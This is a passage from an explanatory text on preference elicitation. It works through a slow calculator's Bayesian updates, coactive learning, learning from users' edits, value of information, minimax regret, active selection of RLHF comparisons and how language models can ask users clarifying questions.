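The previous section's slow calculator needed to know *k*, the user's loss per percentage point of error, to decide when to stop. Suppose it considers three values of *k* equally likely, and shows an answer with a 4% error. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each value:

P(*k* | reply) = P(reply | *k*) × P(*k*) / P(reply).

P(reply | *k*) comes from the response model, and P(reply) is the sum of the products on top over all three values of *k*.

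| *k* | Starting probability | Chance of a yes | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

If the user replies yes, the three products are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.033. Dividing each by their sum, 0.433, gives the fourth column.

With the loss formula from the last section, the best time to stop depends only on the average of *k*. Before the reply, that average is 3.0, so the calculator should plan to run for 52 seconds. A no raises this to 70 seconds, and a yes lowers it to 24. Even 24 seconds seems oddly long, since the 4% answer appeared after about six seconds and the user has just accepted it. The reason is the remaining 8% chance that *k* is 8, in which case a 4% error means a loss of 32 points. The response model assumes that one in ten users with that *k* presses yes by mistake. If only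 one in a hundred did, the plan would drop to 14 seconds. The designer's guess about slips therefore matters a good deal, and it would be better to measure how often they happen. Meanwhile, the calculator can let the user take the 4% answer and keep running in the background, since she is no longer waiting.

If the calculator takes every reply at face value, one accidental reply can permanently rule out the user's true value of *k*. Suppose it treats users with *k* = 1/8 as always accepting a 4% error and all others as never accepting one. If a user with *k* = 8 presses yes by accident, her true value drops to probability zero. No later reply can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the current probability. If she rejects a 4% error on her next sum, every value of *k* has probability zero. With a one-in-ten chance of a slip on each reply, the true value is still possible after ten replies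 only 35% of the time.

The softer response model recovers. After the mistaken yes and two rejections on later sums, the probability of *k* = 1/8 has fallen from 0.69 to 0.04. It takes five rejections before *k* = 8 becomes the likeliest value, since a user with *k* = 1 would also reject most 4% answers. (This treats her slips as independent of each other, which they may not be.)

The response model can also allow for the other meanings of "no". Suppose there is a 20% chance that the calculator has worked out the wrong thing, such as the wrong month, and that 95% of users would then press "no" whatever their *k*. After a "no", the probabilities for the three values of *k* are 0.14, 0.39 and 0.47, a smaller shift than before. The chance that the calculator has worked out the wrong thing rises to 30%, and if it has, another minute of computing would be wasted. Replacing the "no" button with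 "more exact", "not what I meant" and "show it differently" removes most of the doubt about what the user meant and adds only a few words to the screen.

### Choosing between two answers

For a choice between answers *A* and *B*, the usual response model is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the answers have utilities *u*(*A*) and *u*(*B*), the user picks *A* with probability

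P(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)))).

If the two options have equal utility, the probability of choosing *A* is 50%, and it approaches 100% as *A*'s utility rises above the other's. Designers often divide the difference in utility by a number called the temperature, which is high for users who choose erratically and low for consistent ones. Biyik and colleagues use a version for larger sets, in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to the exponential of its utility.

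Suppose the slow calculator offers an answer with a 4% error now or one with a 1% error after 100 seconds. For a user with *k* = 1, the losses are 4.25 and 5 points, a difference of 0.75, so she takes the quick answer 68% of the time. A user with *k* = 1/8 takes it 97% of the time. For a user with *k* = 8, waiting is better by 20.25 points, and the formula implies that she wrongly takes the quick answer about once in 600 million choices. People are less reliable than that because they sometimes press the wrong button however much is at stake, so a sensible designer adds a small fixed chance of a random press.

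If 5% of presses are random and she chooses to wait, the probabilities for the three values of *k* become 0.04, 0.24 and 0.72. After a plain no, the probability of *k* = 8 was only 0.53. With these invented numbers, the choice gives stronger evidence about *k* because it states the wait that more precision requires. Someone who presses no has asked for more precision without committing to that wait.

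But the formula uses only the difference between the two utilities. If both answers used the wrong month and were equally bad, she would still choose between them in the same way. The calculator would learn how she trades error against time, but not that both answers were worthless. A "neither" button would help here too.

### When the user improves the answer

Sometimes the user can change an answer as well as judge it. In coactive learning (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012, *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*), the user returns a slightly better answer, which need not be the best one, and the system adjusts its estimate of her preferences to favour that answer.

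The system describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and scores it by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. It shows the user the answer with the highest score. When she returns a better one, the system subtracts the features of its answer from those of hers and adds each difference to the corresponding weight.

Suppose a program plans five-hour days out. It gives each park hour a weight of 2 and each museum hour a weight of 1, so it proposes five hours in parks. The user replaces one park hour with a museum hour. The program then lowers the park weight by one, to 1, and raises the museum weight by one, to 2, so tomorrow's plan will have more museum hours.

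Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a bound on the average regret after *T* rounds:

average regret ≤ 2*R*‖*w*‖ / (*α*√*T*) + (average shortfall) / *α*.

Here *w* is the user's true list of weights, ‖*w*‖ is its length as a vector and *R* is the greatest length that a list of features can have. *α* describes how helpful her corrections are. If *α* is 0.1, each correction should close at least a tenth of the gap between the answer shown and the best one available. The shortfall is the amount by which her corrections miss that standard. If they always meet it, the shortfall is zero and the average regret falls as 1/√*T*, so halving the regret takes four times as many rounds.

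The proof uses two facts about the weights. First, they can't grow quickly. The system always shows the answer it scores highest, so the user's version never scores better under the current weights. This limits the weights' length to at most 2*R*√*T* after *T* rounds. Second, every real improvement moves the weights towards the user's true weights by exactly the utility she gained. If the improvements stayed large, the weights would eventually exceed their maximum length, so the improvements must shrink, and so must the distance from the best answer. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no other method can beat the 1/√*T* rate in general.

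The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The user's utility is a weighted sum of features that the system already has.
- Her weights stay the same throughout.
- The system can find the highest-scoring answer.
- Her corrections are real improvements, at least on average.

When the last of these fails, regret stops falling before it reaches zero. This happened when they used real relevance ratings of web pages, which no weighted sum could fit exactly. Over most of the run, their method still did better than a standard ranking program they retrained repeatedly, and it took about 30 minutes, compared with 20 hours for the ranking program.

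The corrections don't have to be deliberate. In an earlier study, 16 students had looked up answers to ten questions on Google. Shivaswamy and Joachims took each list of results, moved the clicked pages to the top and used human judgements of relevance to compare the new list with the original. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the rest, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. This is decent evidence that clicks can stand in for corrections in web search, though the group was small.

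The bound concerns an average over many rounds, so it does not guarantee the result of any single exchange. A search engine gets that many rounds, unlike a calculator that someone opens twice a year.

### Adding what the system left out

The day planner has no feature for variety, so no pair of weights can express a taste for a mix of parks and museums. With weights of 1 for parks and 2 for museums, it proposes five hours of museums. If the user likes some of each, she swaps one hour of museums for a park, and the weights return to 2 and 1. The next day the planner proposes five hours of parks again, and this cycle can repeat forever.

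*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) lets the system ask for the missing feature. After each correction, the system checks whether any set of weights would rank each of the user's versions above the answer it replaced. No such weights exist for the planner, because museums must count for more than parks to explain the first correction and for less to explain the second. So the planner asks the user why her version is better. She replies that she wants both in one day, and the planner adds a feature that is 1 for mixed days and 0 for others. The new feature starts with a weight of zero, and the usual update raises it to 1. A mixed day now scores as high as a day of nothing but parks, and one more correction makes it score higher.

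The regret bound has an extra term for the utility from features the system still lacks. Asking for critiques more often shrinks that term but takes more of the user's time.

Teso and colleagues tested the method by having it plan trips for 20 simulated users, choosing from ten Italian cities and 15 activities. The system started with 25 features and could acquire up to 92 more. From about the 50th round, it did as well as ordinary coactive learning that started with 60% of all the features, even though it ended up with only about 20% of them. In a simpler task with 50 possible features, the method took 41 rounds to reach the best answer for the median user. Ordinary coactive learning took 11 rounds with every feature, and never reached the best answer when it lacked some of them.

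So knowing all the user's criteria in advance is better, but usually nobody does, and the method does well in that case. Its weak point is the check, which assumes that every correction is right. One careless swap can create a contradiction that no new feature resolves, and the user might then have to answer "why?" after every round. Teso and colleagues say that this didn't happen in their tests. Their simulated users did make mistakes, but when asked for a reason they always named a real criterion from a fixed list, which most people couldn't do.

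### Edits to a language model's text

People who use language models to write emails already correct the drafts, because they need to send them. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents CIPHER, a program that turns these edits into descriptions of the user's preferences. CIPHER prompts a language model to infer what preference would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief", and stores the description with the original document. When a new document arrives, it finds the five most similar old ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions. The user can read and correct these descriptions, which she couldn't do with a list of weights.

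GPT-4 played the user over 200 rounds, with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. Compared with no learning, CIPHER cut the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Three people also edited 20 texts, some written by CIPHER and some by a version that knew the true preferences. CIPHER's texts needed about twice as much editing as the other version's. The researchers had told the people which preferences to follow, so this test measured how well CIPHER's texts fitted a description. It is only weak evidence about whether CIPHER could work out what a real person wants.

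A user's edit can serve as training data in at least three ways. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) treats the edited text as an example to imitate, treats it as preferred to the original, or uses the number of changes as a penalty. The paper also shows that the preference follows the Bradley–Terry formula if users turn worse texts into better ones more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much more likely an ideal writer would be to produce the better one.

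They trained models on edits from two kinds of simulated user, one who fixed everything she disliked and one who fixed only some of it. The figures for summaries show how much editing the trained models' texts still needed, relative to their length:

| Training method | Edits that fixed everything | Edits that fixed some things |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
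| Prefer it to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation worked when the edits were thorough and barely helped when they were partial, as one would expect, since a half-fixed text is a poor example to imitate. For summaries, combining imitation with a preference for the edited text worked best by a wide margin. For emails, the preference alone did as well as or better than the combination. A designer who doesn't know how thorough her users are should probably not rely on only one way of learning from their edits.

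Counting changes can also understate how serious an error is in a loop like the calculator's. If a user corrects "250" to "205", she has only swapped two digits, but she would have bought the wrong tank if she had relied on the original number.

### What carries over to the next task

The user who wanted two more digits in her rainwater estimate may have wanted them because her tank holds 255 litres. If the calculator assumes she always wants that much precision, it will make her wait for digits she doesn't need when she estimates, say, how much paint to buy tomorrow.

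One remedy is for the calculator to carry over only part of what it learned. Suppose the designer thinks there is an even chance that the next sum calls for the same *k*, and that otherwise the three values are equally likely again. After a no today, the calculator starts tomorrow with probabilities of 0.20, 0.37 and 0.43 instead of 0.06, 0.41 and 0.53. It still favours precision, but a single yes can now reverse that. It takes several tasks with the same user to find out whether an even chance was the right guess. Biyik and colleagues use a similar idea in their recommender, which keeps a range of tastes for each user and treats her mood or situation today as one draw from that range.

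Applying a user's preferences too broadly can be worse than learning nothing. Gao and colleagues tested two programs that combined all of a user's edits into one description and applied it to every document. When writing summaries, both needed more editing than a program that never learned. A preference for emojis in posts about research papers, for example, did not help with notes on a Wikipedia page.

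Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, sort feedback by whether every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy it. If so, as with a corrected fact or a length limit that the user had asked for, their system changes the model's default behaviour. If the feedback favours one good answer among several, such as an explanation that uses a kitchen analogy, a separate component learns when users want that kind of change. Unrelated requests and unclear remarks change nothing. The language model that sorted feedback from real conversations put about 19% in the first group, 43% in the second and 38% in the third. Using both of the first two groups to change the defaults gave worse results on all three benchmarks used for this comparison.

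By these figures, well under a quarter of what users say supports a change to the defaults. The system learns from many people's conversations at once, so those defaults apply to everyone. A request for two digits might apply only to this sum, to this user in general, or to all users. Li and colleagues' test can distinguish requests specific to this sum from those that apply to all users, but it can't identify preferences specific to this user.

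In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) keep what they learn about a person as a short list of rules, for example that she avoids caffeine after lunch. A rule like this includes the situation it applies to, so it can carry over to new tasks without applying everywhere. In a study with 30 participants, choices based on the rules were right 84% of the time on familiar kitchen tasks and 87% on new kinds of task, compared with 61% and 81% for CIPHER. A system that kept the whole conversation scored 85% on the new tasks, so the rules had only a slight advantage over it there.

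Their system changes a rule only if the new version does at least as well on the decisions the user has already judged. This check stops one ambiguous reply from overwriting a rule that was working. The check also relies on their assumption that the user's preferences are stable. If she starts drinking coffee in the afternoon, all her earlier decisions count against the new rule, and the system may keep bringing her water.

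## Deciding whether to ask, and what

A question takes up the user's time even if her reply is useless. Before asking, the calculator should estimate how much a reply is likely to help and whether that justifies interrupting her.

Before considering any particular question, the slow calculator can work out the most that asking about *k*, the user's loss per percentage point of error, could reduce the expected loss. It still treats 1/8, 1 and 8 as equally likely values of *k*. If it asks nothing, its best plan is to run for 52.5 seconds, with an expected loss of 6.30 points. If it knew *k*, it would run for 6.25, 25 or 100 seconds, and the average loss would be 5.25 points. Knowing *k* would therefore reduce the expected loss by 1.05 points, about as much as the user loses by waiting 26 seconds at 0.04 points a second. If an interruption bothers her more than that wait, no question about *k*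 is worth asking.

Suppose it bothers her less, and the calculator can ask one of two questions before it starts. The response model gives these chances of a yes:

| Question | *k* = 1/8 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Would 4% do?" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B: "Would 2% do?" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

### Information gain

The usual rule in active learning is to ask the question with the greatest information gain. This requires a measure of uncertainty, and the standard one is entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the probabilities of the possible values. Entropy is zero when one value is certain. For three equally likely values it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The information gain of a question *q* is the expected fall in entropy:

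IG(*q*) = H(*k*) − Σ P(*r*) H(*k* | *r*),

where the sum runs over the possible replies *r*.

A yes to question A leaves 1.14 bits of uncertainty, and a no leaves 1.25 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each reply, is 1.20 bits, so the gain is 0.38 bits. Question B has exactly the same gain, because swapping yes with no and *k* = 1/8 with *k* = 8 turns one question into the other. This rule therefore gives no basis for choosing between them.

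### Expected value of information

The expected value of information measures how much a reply improves the decision that follows. In terms of loss,

EVOI(*q*) = L − Σ P(*r*) L(*r*),

where L is the expected loss of the best plan now and L(*r*) is the expected loss of the best plan after reply *r*.

| Question | Reply | Chance of this reply | Best running time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
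| A | Yes | 0.43 | 24 seconds | 2.86 |
| A | No | 0.57 | 70 seconds | 8.36 |
| B | Yes | 0.57 | 24 seconds | 2.90 |
| B | No | 0.43 | 81 seconds | 9.66 |

Asking A lowers the expected loss by 0.32 points, from 6.30 to 5.98. Asking B lowers it by 0.47 points, to 5.83. The calculator should therefore choose B over A, and should ask it only if the user would mind the interruption less than a wait of about 12 seconds. For A the limit is about 8 seconds.

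B is better because it distinguishes *k* = 1 from *k* = 8 well, whereas A does so for *k* = 1/8 and *k* = 1. With the 25-second plan that suits *k* = 1, a user with *k* = 8 loses an extra 5 points, but a user with *k* = 1/8 loses only an extra half point. Entropy does not account for this difference in losses.

Information gain can also rank the worse question higher. Suppose the designer rewords A so that users misunderstand it less often, and the chances of a yes become 0.95, 0.2 and 0.05. The reworded question yields 0.54 bits, compared with 0.38 for B, but saves only 0.42 points, still less than B saves.

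Once the calculator has asked B, it has less to gain from another question. Also asking the original A would save another 0.13 points on average, or about 3 seconds of waiting. If the interruption takes 5 seconds of the user's time, the calculator should ask only B and then do the sum.

Information gain is still a reasonable choice when nobody knows yet which decisions the answers will serve. A calculator that builds a profile of its user for hundreds of future sums can't work out the loss on each one, but it can compute entropy without them. For a single decision with roughly known losses, the value of information is the better rule. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, adopt it for that reason and observe that it often produces better questions than rules that reduce uncertainty for its own sake.

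Its main weakness is that it depends on many assumed numbers. B ranks above A only because users with *k* = 8 are assumed to be common. If only 1% of users have *k* = 8 and the rest divide equally between the other two values, A saves 0.07 points and B saves 0.03, so A is the better question, but neither is worth a two-second interruption. A calculator that assigns probability 1 to a single value of *k* never asks, even if that value is wrong.

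The calculation can also be slow. For every possible reply to every possible question, the system has to update its probabilities and find the best decision again. This is fast with three values of *k*, but with thousands of products and a dozen features it can take too long for a live conversation.

### Worst-case regret

Sometimes a designer has no idea how common each kind of user is. Minimax regret does without probabilities. The system keeps a set *K* of values that *k* might have, and for each plan it finds the user who would lose most by it, compared with the plan that suits her best. It then picks the plan for which this greatest regret is smallest:

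MMR(*K*) = min over *t* of [ max over *k* in *K* of ( loss(*t*, *k*) − lowest loss for *k* ) ].

The slow calculator should run for 49 seconds. Users with *k* = 1/8 and *k* = 8 then both have a regret of 1.39 points, and a shorter or longer run would increase the regret for one of them.

To choose a question, the system supposes that it gets the least helpful reply and asks how much regret would remain:

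WR(*q*) = max over replies *r* of MMR(*K* after *r*).

The best question is the one with the lowest WR. Suppose that only users with *k* = 1/8 accept 4%, that everyone except users with *k* = 8 accepts 2%, and that nobody makes mistakes. The worst reply to A is no, which leaves *k* = 1 and *k* = 8 as possibilities, with a regret of 0.71 points. The worst reply to B is yes, which leaves *k* = 1/8 and *k* = 1, with a regret of 0.18. This rule also picks B, without needing an estimate of how many users are of each type.

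Finding the question with the lowest WR can take a lot of computing, so Viappiani and Boutilier also describe a shortcut. The system asks the user to compare its current recommendation with the option that makes that recommendation look worst. For the calculator, this means comparing 49 seconds with either 100 or 6.25, since both give the same regret. If the system picks 100, the reply separates *k* = 8 from the rest, as B does; if it picks 6.25, the reply separates *k* = 1/8, as A does. The shortcut is quick and works well in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to find the better question.

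The rule's guarantee holds for every user in the set, which is attractive when a bad recommendation would have serious consequences, but it fails if a reply is wrong. If a user with *k* = 8 presses yes to B by accident, the calculator stops after 15 seconds and she loses 21.2 points instead of 12. Her regret is over 9 points, although the calculator guaranteed at most 0.18. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) gives this weakness as the reason to look for an alternative, but also finds Bayesian methods too slow for many live uses.

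Their alternative is to draw a large number of possible preference weightings at random and count how many of the user's answers each one contradicts. The program keeps the weightings with the fewest contradictions, plus any within a fixed margin of that number, and stops asking when the same option is best under every weighting it has kept. Suppose the user gets one answer in ten wrong, and a false weighting implies a different answer from her true one on ten of the questions. On average, her answers to those ten will contradict the true weighting once and the false one nine times, so a margin of two or three usually keeps the true weighting and excludes the false one.

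Minimax regret also doesn't depend on how rare each kind of user is. The calculator would run for 49 seconds for every user, even if only one in a million had *k* = 8.

### When the answer can be the question

The user gets nothing from questions A and B except a better plan later. A system that displays real options can learn from her choice while also giving her something she can use. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that in some important cases the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about, so the system doesn't have to show her less appealing options to learn what she likes.

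A set of options can be valued as a recommendation or as a question. As a recommendation, its value is the expected utility of whichever option the user takes from it. As a question, its value is the expected utility of the best single recommendation the system can make after learning which option she chose.

Suppose the slow calculator may offer two running times, and the user always picks the one that suits her better. The best pair is 17 seconds and 100 seconds. Users with *k* = 1/8 or *k* = 1 take the short run, which gives an error of 2.4%, and users with *k* = 8 take the long one. The expected loss is 5.36 points, so this choice achieves nearly all of the possible saving of 1.05. Offering this pair is also the best question of its kind. If she picks 17 seconds, *k* must be 1/8 or 1, and 17 seconds is the best running time for that mixture of users.

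Listing the two plans that score highest individually would work badly, because they would be something like 52 and 53 seconds, too alike for the choice between them to help much. Many recommenders rank options this way, but Viappiani and Boutilier point out that such lists are generally not the best ones to show.

The proof improves any set of options by replacing each one with the best plan for the users who would choose it. Suppose the calculator offers 40 seconds or 60. Users with *k* = 1/8 or *k* = 1 would choose 40, and users with *k* = 8 would choose 60, so the replacements are 17 and 100. The two pairs are equally good as questions because they divide the users in the same way, but 40 or 60 is worse as a recommendation, with an expected loss of 5.90.

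The same replacement works for any set. The new set, used as a recommendation, is worth at least as much as the old set used as a question, because each user can take the plan the system would have given her after her reply, or one she likes better. So no set can be a better question than the best recommendation set. If one were, replacing its options would produce a recommendation set better than the best one. Viappiani and Boutilier prove a matching result for minimax regret, under which the calculator would offer 15 seconds or 100.

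The system therefore never needs to ask about products that don't exist. For any question that includes one, there is a question at least as good that uses only real products. Lin and colleagues did ask about hypothetical outcomes, but their experiments hadn't been run yet, so the decision-maker couldn't choose among finished designs.

For the calculator, the result means that a provisional answer can also serve as a question. After 17 seconds it displays its figure with the 2.4% error and two buttons, "use this" and "wait for 1%". It can keep computing while she decides, so the question takes only the moment she needs to read it. But the theorem concerns the best set, and a provisional answer shown at an arbitrary moment may be neither a good recommendation nor a good question.

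The result also has limits:

- **Mistakes.** If the user picks each inferior option with some small fixed probability, the result still holds, provided the system may show fewer options than the maximum. If her mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so that she slips more often when options are close, the best recommendation set is only close to the best question. Under that formula a user with *k* = 1 would choose correctly between 40 and 60 seconds only 62% of the time, compared with 87% for 17 and 100, so two questions that were equally good without mistakes no longer are.
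- **Other kinds of question.** The theorem compares sets of options with other sets of the same size. "What size is your tank?" isn't a set of options, and it might well be more useful than any of them.
- **One question at a time.** The proof assumes that the system makes its final recommendation straight after the reply. With several questions to come, a different first set could be better.

*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) uses this kind of question to help people choose a flat to rent. The program shows two flats at a time and picks the pair for which the expected utility of the better flat is highest, which is the noise-free recommendation score for a set of two. In simulations, the full method ranked pairs of flats more accurately than a plain version. The reported improvements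 come from compressing the flats' features and from a better starting estimate of what the user wants, so they are not evidence for the question rule. The test also doesn't match the rule's purpose, which is to find one very good flat. It measures how many pairs the program ranks correctly, including pairs of flats that the user would never consider.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

A system that has guessed what the user wants can act on the guess, ask first, or do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz reduced this choice to two thresholds on the probability that the guess is right. His main example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and could help schedule a meeting. LookOut went ahead if the probability that the user wanted this help was above the higher threshold, asked if it was between the two, and did nothing if it was below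 the lower one.

The thresholds come from comparing expected losses. Suppose the calculator estimates a probability *p* that the user wants her rainwater in gallons. If it does nothing and she wanted gallons, she loses 4 points converting the figure herself, so doing nothing has an expected loss of 4*p*. If it switches to gallons and she wanted litres, she may misread the figure and buy the wrong tank, a loss of 10 points, so switching has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*). Asking has a loss of 1 point whichever unit she wants, and she always answers correctly.

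Silence is best while 4*p* is below 1, or when *p* is below 25%. Switching is best once 10(1 − *p*) falls below 1, or when *p* is above 90%. In between, the calculator should ask. If it couldn't ask, it should switch only above about 71%, the point where silence and switching are equally bad.

A reply is also most useful at that crossing point. At 71%, the calculator loses 2.86 points on average whichever way it guesses, and a reliable answer removes that whole loss. So if an interruption is worse for the user than losing 2.86 points, asking is never the best choice, whatever the probability. As she gets busier, the range of probabilities at which the calculator should ask shrinks and eventually disappears. With the same guess about her, it might ask on a quiet afternoon but not when she is on the phone to the tank supplier.

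The thresholds are easy to apply and explain, but they depend on an accurate probability. If the calculator assigns a 95% probability to guesses that are right 80% of the time, it will switch units without asking in cases where it should have asked.

### Looking more than one question ahead

All the rules so far score a question by what would happen if the system decided right after the reply, so they can score two questions as worthless even when asking both would be useful.

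Suppose the calculator has a 4% answer ready, and a more exact one matters only if the user already owns her tank and an overflow would damage something. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true. If both are true, stopping now loses 10 points. Otherwise, it loses nothing. Waiting for the more exact answer loses 6 points.

Before any questions, the chance that precision matters is one in four, so stopping has an expected loss of 2.5 points and the calculator should stop. If it asks whether she owns the tank and she says yes, the chance rises to one half and the expected loss from stopping rises to 5 points. That is still less than 6, so it should still stop. Since neither reply changes the decision, the question has a value of zero. The same is true if it asks only about damage, so a calculator that looks only one question ahead will ask nothing.

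Asking both questions would help. In a quarter of cases the user says yes twice, and the calculator then waits and saves her 4 points, which is 1 point on average. It needs the second question only if she says yes to the first, so it asks 1.5 questions on average. If each question loses her 0.2 points, she loses 0.3 points on average by answering, less than the 1 point she saves.

Boutilier's formulation from 2002 finds such pairs. He treated elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a model of a series of decisions in which the decision-maker never sees the true state directly. Here the hidden state is what the user really wants, and her replies are clues to it. If *b* stands for the system's current probabilities, the lowest loss it can expect is

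V(*b*) = the smaller of L(*b*) and min over *q* of [ *c*(*q*) + Σ P(*r*) V(*b* after *r*) ],

where L(*b*) is the loss from deciding now and *c*(*q*) is the cost of asking *q*. The important part is that V appears on both sides. The value of a question includes the value of whatever the system would ask next, so the tank question gets credit for making the damage question worth asking.

Planning several questions ahead takes a lot of computing. With 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 200 combinations of one question and its reply. There are about 40,000 sequences of two questions and their replies, and about 8 million sequences of three. Viappiani and Boutilier agree that planning a whole sequence generally improves recommendations faster, but they consider the POMDP impractical to solve for any nontrivial problem.

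In simple cases a designer can avoid the problem by merging the questions. "Do you have a tank that would do damage if it overflowed?" needs only one reply, so the one-step rule values it correctly. This works only if the designer notices that the two facts belong together.

In *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (2024), Martin, Boutilier and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed to plan further ahead. Earlier methods kept explicit probabilities over the user's tastes and updated them for every imagined reply, which was slow. Martin and colleagues instead trained a neural network on records of past sessions. Given the questions and answers so far, it predicts how the user would reply to the next question and how much she would like the final recommendation. Those two predictions are enough to calculate the value of information.

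To look further ahead, they used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. It tries out sequences of questions with simulated replies and concentrates on those that look promising. They tested it on simulated users built from film ratings and from Amazon reviews of music. The system could ask up to ten questions, such as "do you like science fiction?", and the user had a 10% chance of leaving after each one. Only about a third of users would stay for all ten, so a plan that helps only at the end is of little use.

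The trained networks did at least as well as the explicit probabilities and were usually faster. Checking every sequence of questions gave better recommendations than tree search, but with 100 possible questions it was too slow to go beyond one step. It could go further only on the smallest set of films, which had 18 genres to ask about. The results on speed are promising, but the test conditions were favorable. The simulated users had simple tastes, and the training sessions contained randomly chosen questions, which cover the possibilities far better than a real service's records would.

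### Choosing comparisons for training

Developers who use RLHF also have to decide which questions to ask people, but they do so to train a reward model. They choose which pairs of responses people should compare.

Zhao and Jun start with a pool of such pairs. They describe each pair by a list of features and assume that the difference in reward between its two responses is a weighted sum of these features. They aim to predict the preferred response in every pair with high probability, using as few labels as possible.

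Standard methods look for the pairs whose current estimates are least precise. Zhao and Jun argue that this wastes labels. Suppose the estimated difference in reward for one pair lies between 1 and 5. The interval is wide, but all of it is above zero, so the preferred response is already clear. For another pair, the interval runs from −0.5 to 1. It is much narrower but includes zero, so either response could be the preferred one, and a label for this pair is more useful.

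Their simpler algorithm gives each pair a score:

remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − the size of the estimated difference.

For the wide interval this is 2 − 3 = −1, and for the narrow one it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The algorithm requests a label for the pair with the highest score, updates its estimates and repeats.

They show how many labels this can save in an artificial case with *d* pairs, each of which depends on its own feature. The difference in reward is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number *ε*. A method based only on precision spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of *d*/*ε*² of them, while the new algorithm needs on the order of *d* + 1/*ε*². With 100 pairs and *ε* = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The case suits the algorithm very well, so real savings are likely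 to be smaller.

For their test on real data, Zhao and Jun used a public set of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a final layer on top, requesting labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the algorithm predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods, including random selection of pairs. They also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, then scored the picks with two larger reward models. On average, both gave higher scores to the new algorithm's picks than to those of every alternative, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. No person judged those responses, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model that developers train with it.

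Their second algorithm plans how to divide the labels among the pairs, with a proof that it uses close to the minimum number of labels when no preference is too strong. On 100 artificial pairs, it settled more preferences than the other methods after about 10,000 labels and after 20,000. A company can pay workers for that many labels, but no single user would answer 10,000 questions.

Besides patience, the two tasks differ in which comparisons are worth asking about. The training algorithm concentrates on near-ties, because a reward model has to rank as many pairs correctly as possible and near-ties are the hardest to rank. When one person is making one choice, near-ties are usually the least useful comparisons to ask about. If two flats are almost equally good for her, she loses almost nothing by renting the slightly worse one, so a system that weighs her time against that loss should pick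 either without asking her.

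## Loops run by language models

Suppose the user instead asks a language model, "How much water will I get off my roof in November?" The calculator's designer decided in advance that only error and waiting time matter. A language model first has to work out whether she also cares about the units, the risk of an overflow, the price of a tank or seeing the working. It can then ask about her preferences on any of them.

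A user's words may also need interpreting. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader who says she enjoys articles about tennis. She might follow the professional circuit or want to improve her own serve. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) calls a description soft if it allows many valid interpretations. An essay's "originality", for instance, could lie in its ideas, style or structure. In the paper's formative study, people agreed on which descriptions were softer, and those descriptions drew a wider range of interpretations. The paper's system estimates softness so that it asks only about descriptions that need clarifying.

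The preference model changes as well. After a few questions, the calculator has a table of probabilities for *k*, the user's loss per percentage point of error. A language model often has only the conversation, which it has to interpret again each time it makes a choice. It can state a probability if asked, but it doesn't calculate that number from a response model using Bayes' rule. It therefore can't calculate the value of a question as the calculator does, and has to guess which question will help.

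PrefDisco, the benchmark that tests whether models suit their answers to a particular user, defines more exactly what a model has to learn about that user. Li and colleagues describe a user by the attributes that matter for the task, the user's preferred value for each, and the weight each one carries. An answer's score is the weighted average of its marks on those attributes. Suppose a patient gives empathy a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3. An answer with 2 out of 5 for empathy and 5 for plain language scores 2.9, while one with those marks reversed scores 4.1. The weights and preferred values depend on the situation as well as the person. The same person may want technical terms when studying for a medical exam and plain words when ill.

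Designers have three main ways to build such a loop:

| Design | Where the system keeps the preferences | What chooses the question | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt a model to ask | In the conversation, or in notes on it | The model, following instructions | The instructions |
| Train a model to ask | In the conversation | The model, following what it learned in training | Practice users and a way to score the result |
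| Add an explicit model | In a separate program, as probabilities or constraints | The program, while the language model words the question | A list of dimensions, or a way to build one |

### Prompting a model to ask

Li, Tamkin and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. It works as follows:

1. The instructions tell a language model what to find out, such as which articles a user would like to read, and include all the questions and answers so far.
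2. The model writes the question that it expects to reveal the most, in short and simple language.
3. The user replies in her own words, and the program adds the exchange to the transcript.
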